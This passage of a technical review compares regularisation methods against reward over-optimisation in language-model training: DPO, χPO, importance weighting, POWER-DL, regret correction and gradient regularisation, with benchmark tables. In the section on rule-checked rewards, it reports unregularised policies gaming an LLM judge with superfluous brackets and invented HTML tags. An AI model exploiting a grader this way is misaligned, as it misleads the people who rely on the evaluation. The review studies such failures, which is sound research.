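|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
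| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference isn't significant in the first row, which is the usual setting for DPO. χPO kept the policy much closer to the reference at the same β, so the other rows partly compare strong regularisation with weak. The two methods' best results are nearly equal. The experiment therefore supports χPO mainly as protection against too small a β or too long a run, which is still useful because developers rarely know the right values in advance.

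### Reweighting the comparisons

DPO has an implicit penalty of its own, which works well only near the reference. When Δ, the policy's shift towards the preferred response, is small, the DPO loss is approximately

−ln σ(βΔ) ≈ ln 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The last term discourages large shifts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work showing that this term acts like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy. In ordinary DPO, they come from a fixed dataset. As the policy moves away from the reference, the squared term increasingly lowers the probability of both recorded responses, and that probability goes to responses nobody compared.

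Their remedy is importance weighting, a standard way of estimating averages under one distribution with samples from another. They multiply the loss for each pair by

weight = ( π(a)/π₀(a) ) · ( π(b)/π₀(b) )

and cap the weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. If training has cut the probability of both responses to a tenth of its original value, the pair's weight is 0.01 and it has almost no further effect. Many weights shrink during training, so the method behaves much like early stopping.

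Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate reward model for both the labels and the final judgements. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), DPO and several of its variants performed best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Importance weighting and χPO avoided this decline, and importance weighting settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats.

The gains in dialogue at β = 0.05 were smaller. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 74.0% of the time with importance weighting, 71.1% with DPO and 67.2% with χPO. For models trained on different data, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 6.9% with χPO, 6.3% with importance weighting and 5.8% with DPO. Importance weighting and χPO only limit how far the policy moves without evidence about responses missing from the data; they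 cannot supply that evidence.

### When the comparisons come from another model

Both χPO's guarantee and the argument for importance weighting assume that the reference policy generated the compared responses. Developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. A response can then be common under the reference but rare in the data, so the policy's distance from the reference is a poor measure of how well the data cover the policy's responses.

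Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that two kinds of failure can follow. In the first, a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins by chance, which happens 27% of the time under Bradley–Terry if the other response is better by 1 point. In their three-response example, with rewards between 0 and 1, DPO and IPO then fall at least 0.15 short of the best available policy for any β, and χPO does so for β up to 1/3. The probability of this failure is at least 10% however large the dataset is, because the additional comparisons involve other responses.

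In the second kind, a good response is rare in the data and loses its comparisons by chance. Even if the reference policy was already the best available, DPO makes it worse by more than 0.1 with a probability of at least 10%, again at any β. DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred responses has the same problem, as do χPO and IPO for β up to 1. None of these examples contradicts the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, because they violate its assumption about where the data come from.

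Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, replaces the divergence from the reference with a weighted entropy bonus, and trains the policy against a pessimistic choice of reward instead of the best-fitting one. It also adjusts the recorded labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the policy. Across several datasets, some with responses from other models and some from the starting model, it beat DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It also maintained or improved performance on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where DPO sometimes caused a large drop.

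### Correcting the reward

A more basic objection to any penalty on distance is that it restricts the search without correcting the mistaken reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such constraints can block valuable improvements and distract from the question of which objective to optimise.

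Their alternative assumes that the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ, added up over all responses. For each possible set of true rewards within that budget, they calculate the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for those rewards. They then choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. This largest regret is

δ + ( highest value of r(y) − δ · π(y) over all responses ) − average learned reward

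Responses with a high score and a low probability contribute most to the regret. During training, the correction adds a bonus to their reward.

Suppose three responses have learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. The policy that minimises the worst-case regret gives them probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, splitting the probability between the two close competitors. Ordinary robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case reward, gives 50%, 50% and 0%, which is more cautious because it makes less use of the ranking.

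The correction is less effective against a single large error. In the earlier example, the scores were 0, 1 and 3, and the response that scored 3 really deserved 0. The policy gives that response all its probability until δ exceeds 2, and still gives it 83% when δ = 3, exactly the size of the error. The method allows for the score being wrong, but it also accounts for the large loss from ignoring the response if the score is right.

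Wang and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They let the budget δ grow with the KL divergence from the starting policy. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs, as an improvement over the starting policy:

| Method | Highest gold reward | Learned reward at that point | KL from the start |
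|---|---|---|---|
| Regret correction, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 nats |
| Regret correction, bonus for one sampled response only | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 nats |
| Several reward models, penalising disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 nats |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 nats |

The full correction did best, while the simpler version did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO and PPO. Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence but didn't include it as a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction beats a KL penalty with a well-chosen β. They also used the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the method. A developer without such a model would need fresh human judgements to do the same.

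Their reason for letting the budget grow with the KL divergence also connects the method to the problem of heavy tails. For any positive λ,

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL(π, π₀) + ln( average of e^(λ · error) under π₀ ) ]

where "error" means the absolute error of the learned reward. If large errors are rare enough under the reference, the last term is finite, and a small divergence limits the average error. With heavy-tailed errors, that term is infinite for every λ, and the divergence gives no limit at all. The growing budget therefore relies on much the same condition as the KL penalty.

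### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues suspect that many exploitable errors are sharp peaks in the learned reward, where a slight change in the policy's parameters would lose most of the score. To steer training away from these peaks, gradient regularisation maximises

average reward − γ · ( size of the gradient of the average reward )²

The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes with the parameters, so the second term steers training towards flat regions. To estimate this term, the program nudges the parameters and calculates the gradient again using the same sampled responses. In the mathematics runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

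Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, but the proof applies to continuous actions and assumes that true quality changes smoothly between similar responses. Text doesn't fit these assumptions neatly. The method could also lead the policy to a broad region where the reward is wrong throughout, although the researchers didn't see this happen.

Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty entirely with gradient regularisation on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% under the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For both smaller models, the advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 percentage points. They repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found the largest advantage where the reward model was least accurate.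 With the most accurate reward model, resetting the reference did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

These results also show that the KL penalty was useful on this task. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 20.6% to 27.6% with the penalty, but only to 21.7% without regularisation.

### Rewards checked by rule

Several recipes for reasoning models in 2025 nevertheless dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples and note that the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. By 2026, however, Lambert cited Kimi K3 among the recipes without it.

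These recipes rely heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference, because it wasn't fitted to the reference's responses. This removes the main reason for the penalty, which still limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the best penalised policy solves it only 13% of the time, whereas the best policy without a penalty always solves it. The penalty is most restrictive on problems the reference rarely solves, where there is most room for improvement.

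Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same task. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, either with a rule that checked the answer or with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that judged it. The judge had the correct answer in front of it. The table shows accuracy on test problems, in per cent:

| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
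|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained without the penalty, but improved by 18 points when trained with it. Policies trained without the penalty learned to confuse the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

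The models are small, and the results for the larger one come from single runs. A prompted judge also differs from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. But the problems and correct answers were the same in both conditions, so the contrast is good evidence that whether the penalty can be dropped safely depends on how the reward is calculated. The success of GLM-4.5 and similar recipes therefore doesn't establish that dropping it is safe with learned rewards.

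Rule-based rewards are imperfect objectives too. In the GSM8K runs, the rule also rewarded the required answer format, and the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model concentrated too much on this easier part of the reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without regularisation improved during the first 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth of the questions and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over those 750 steps.
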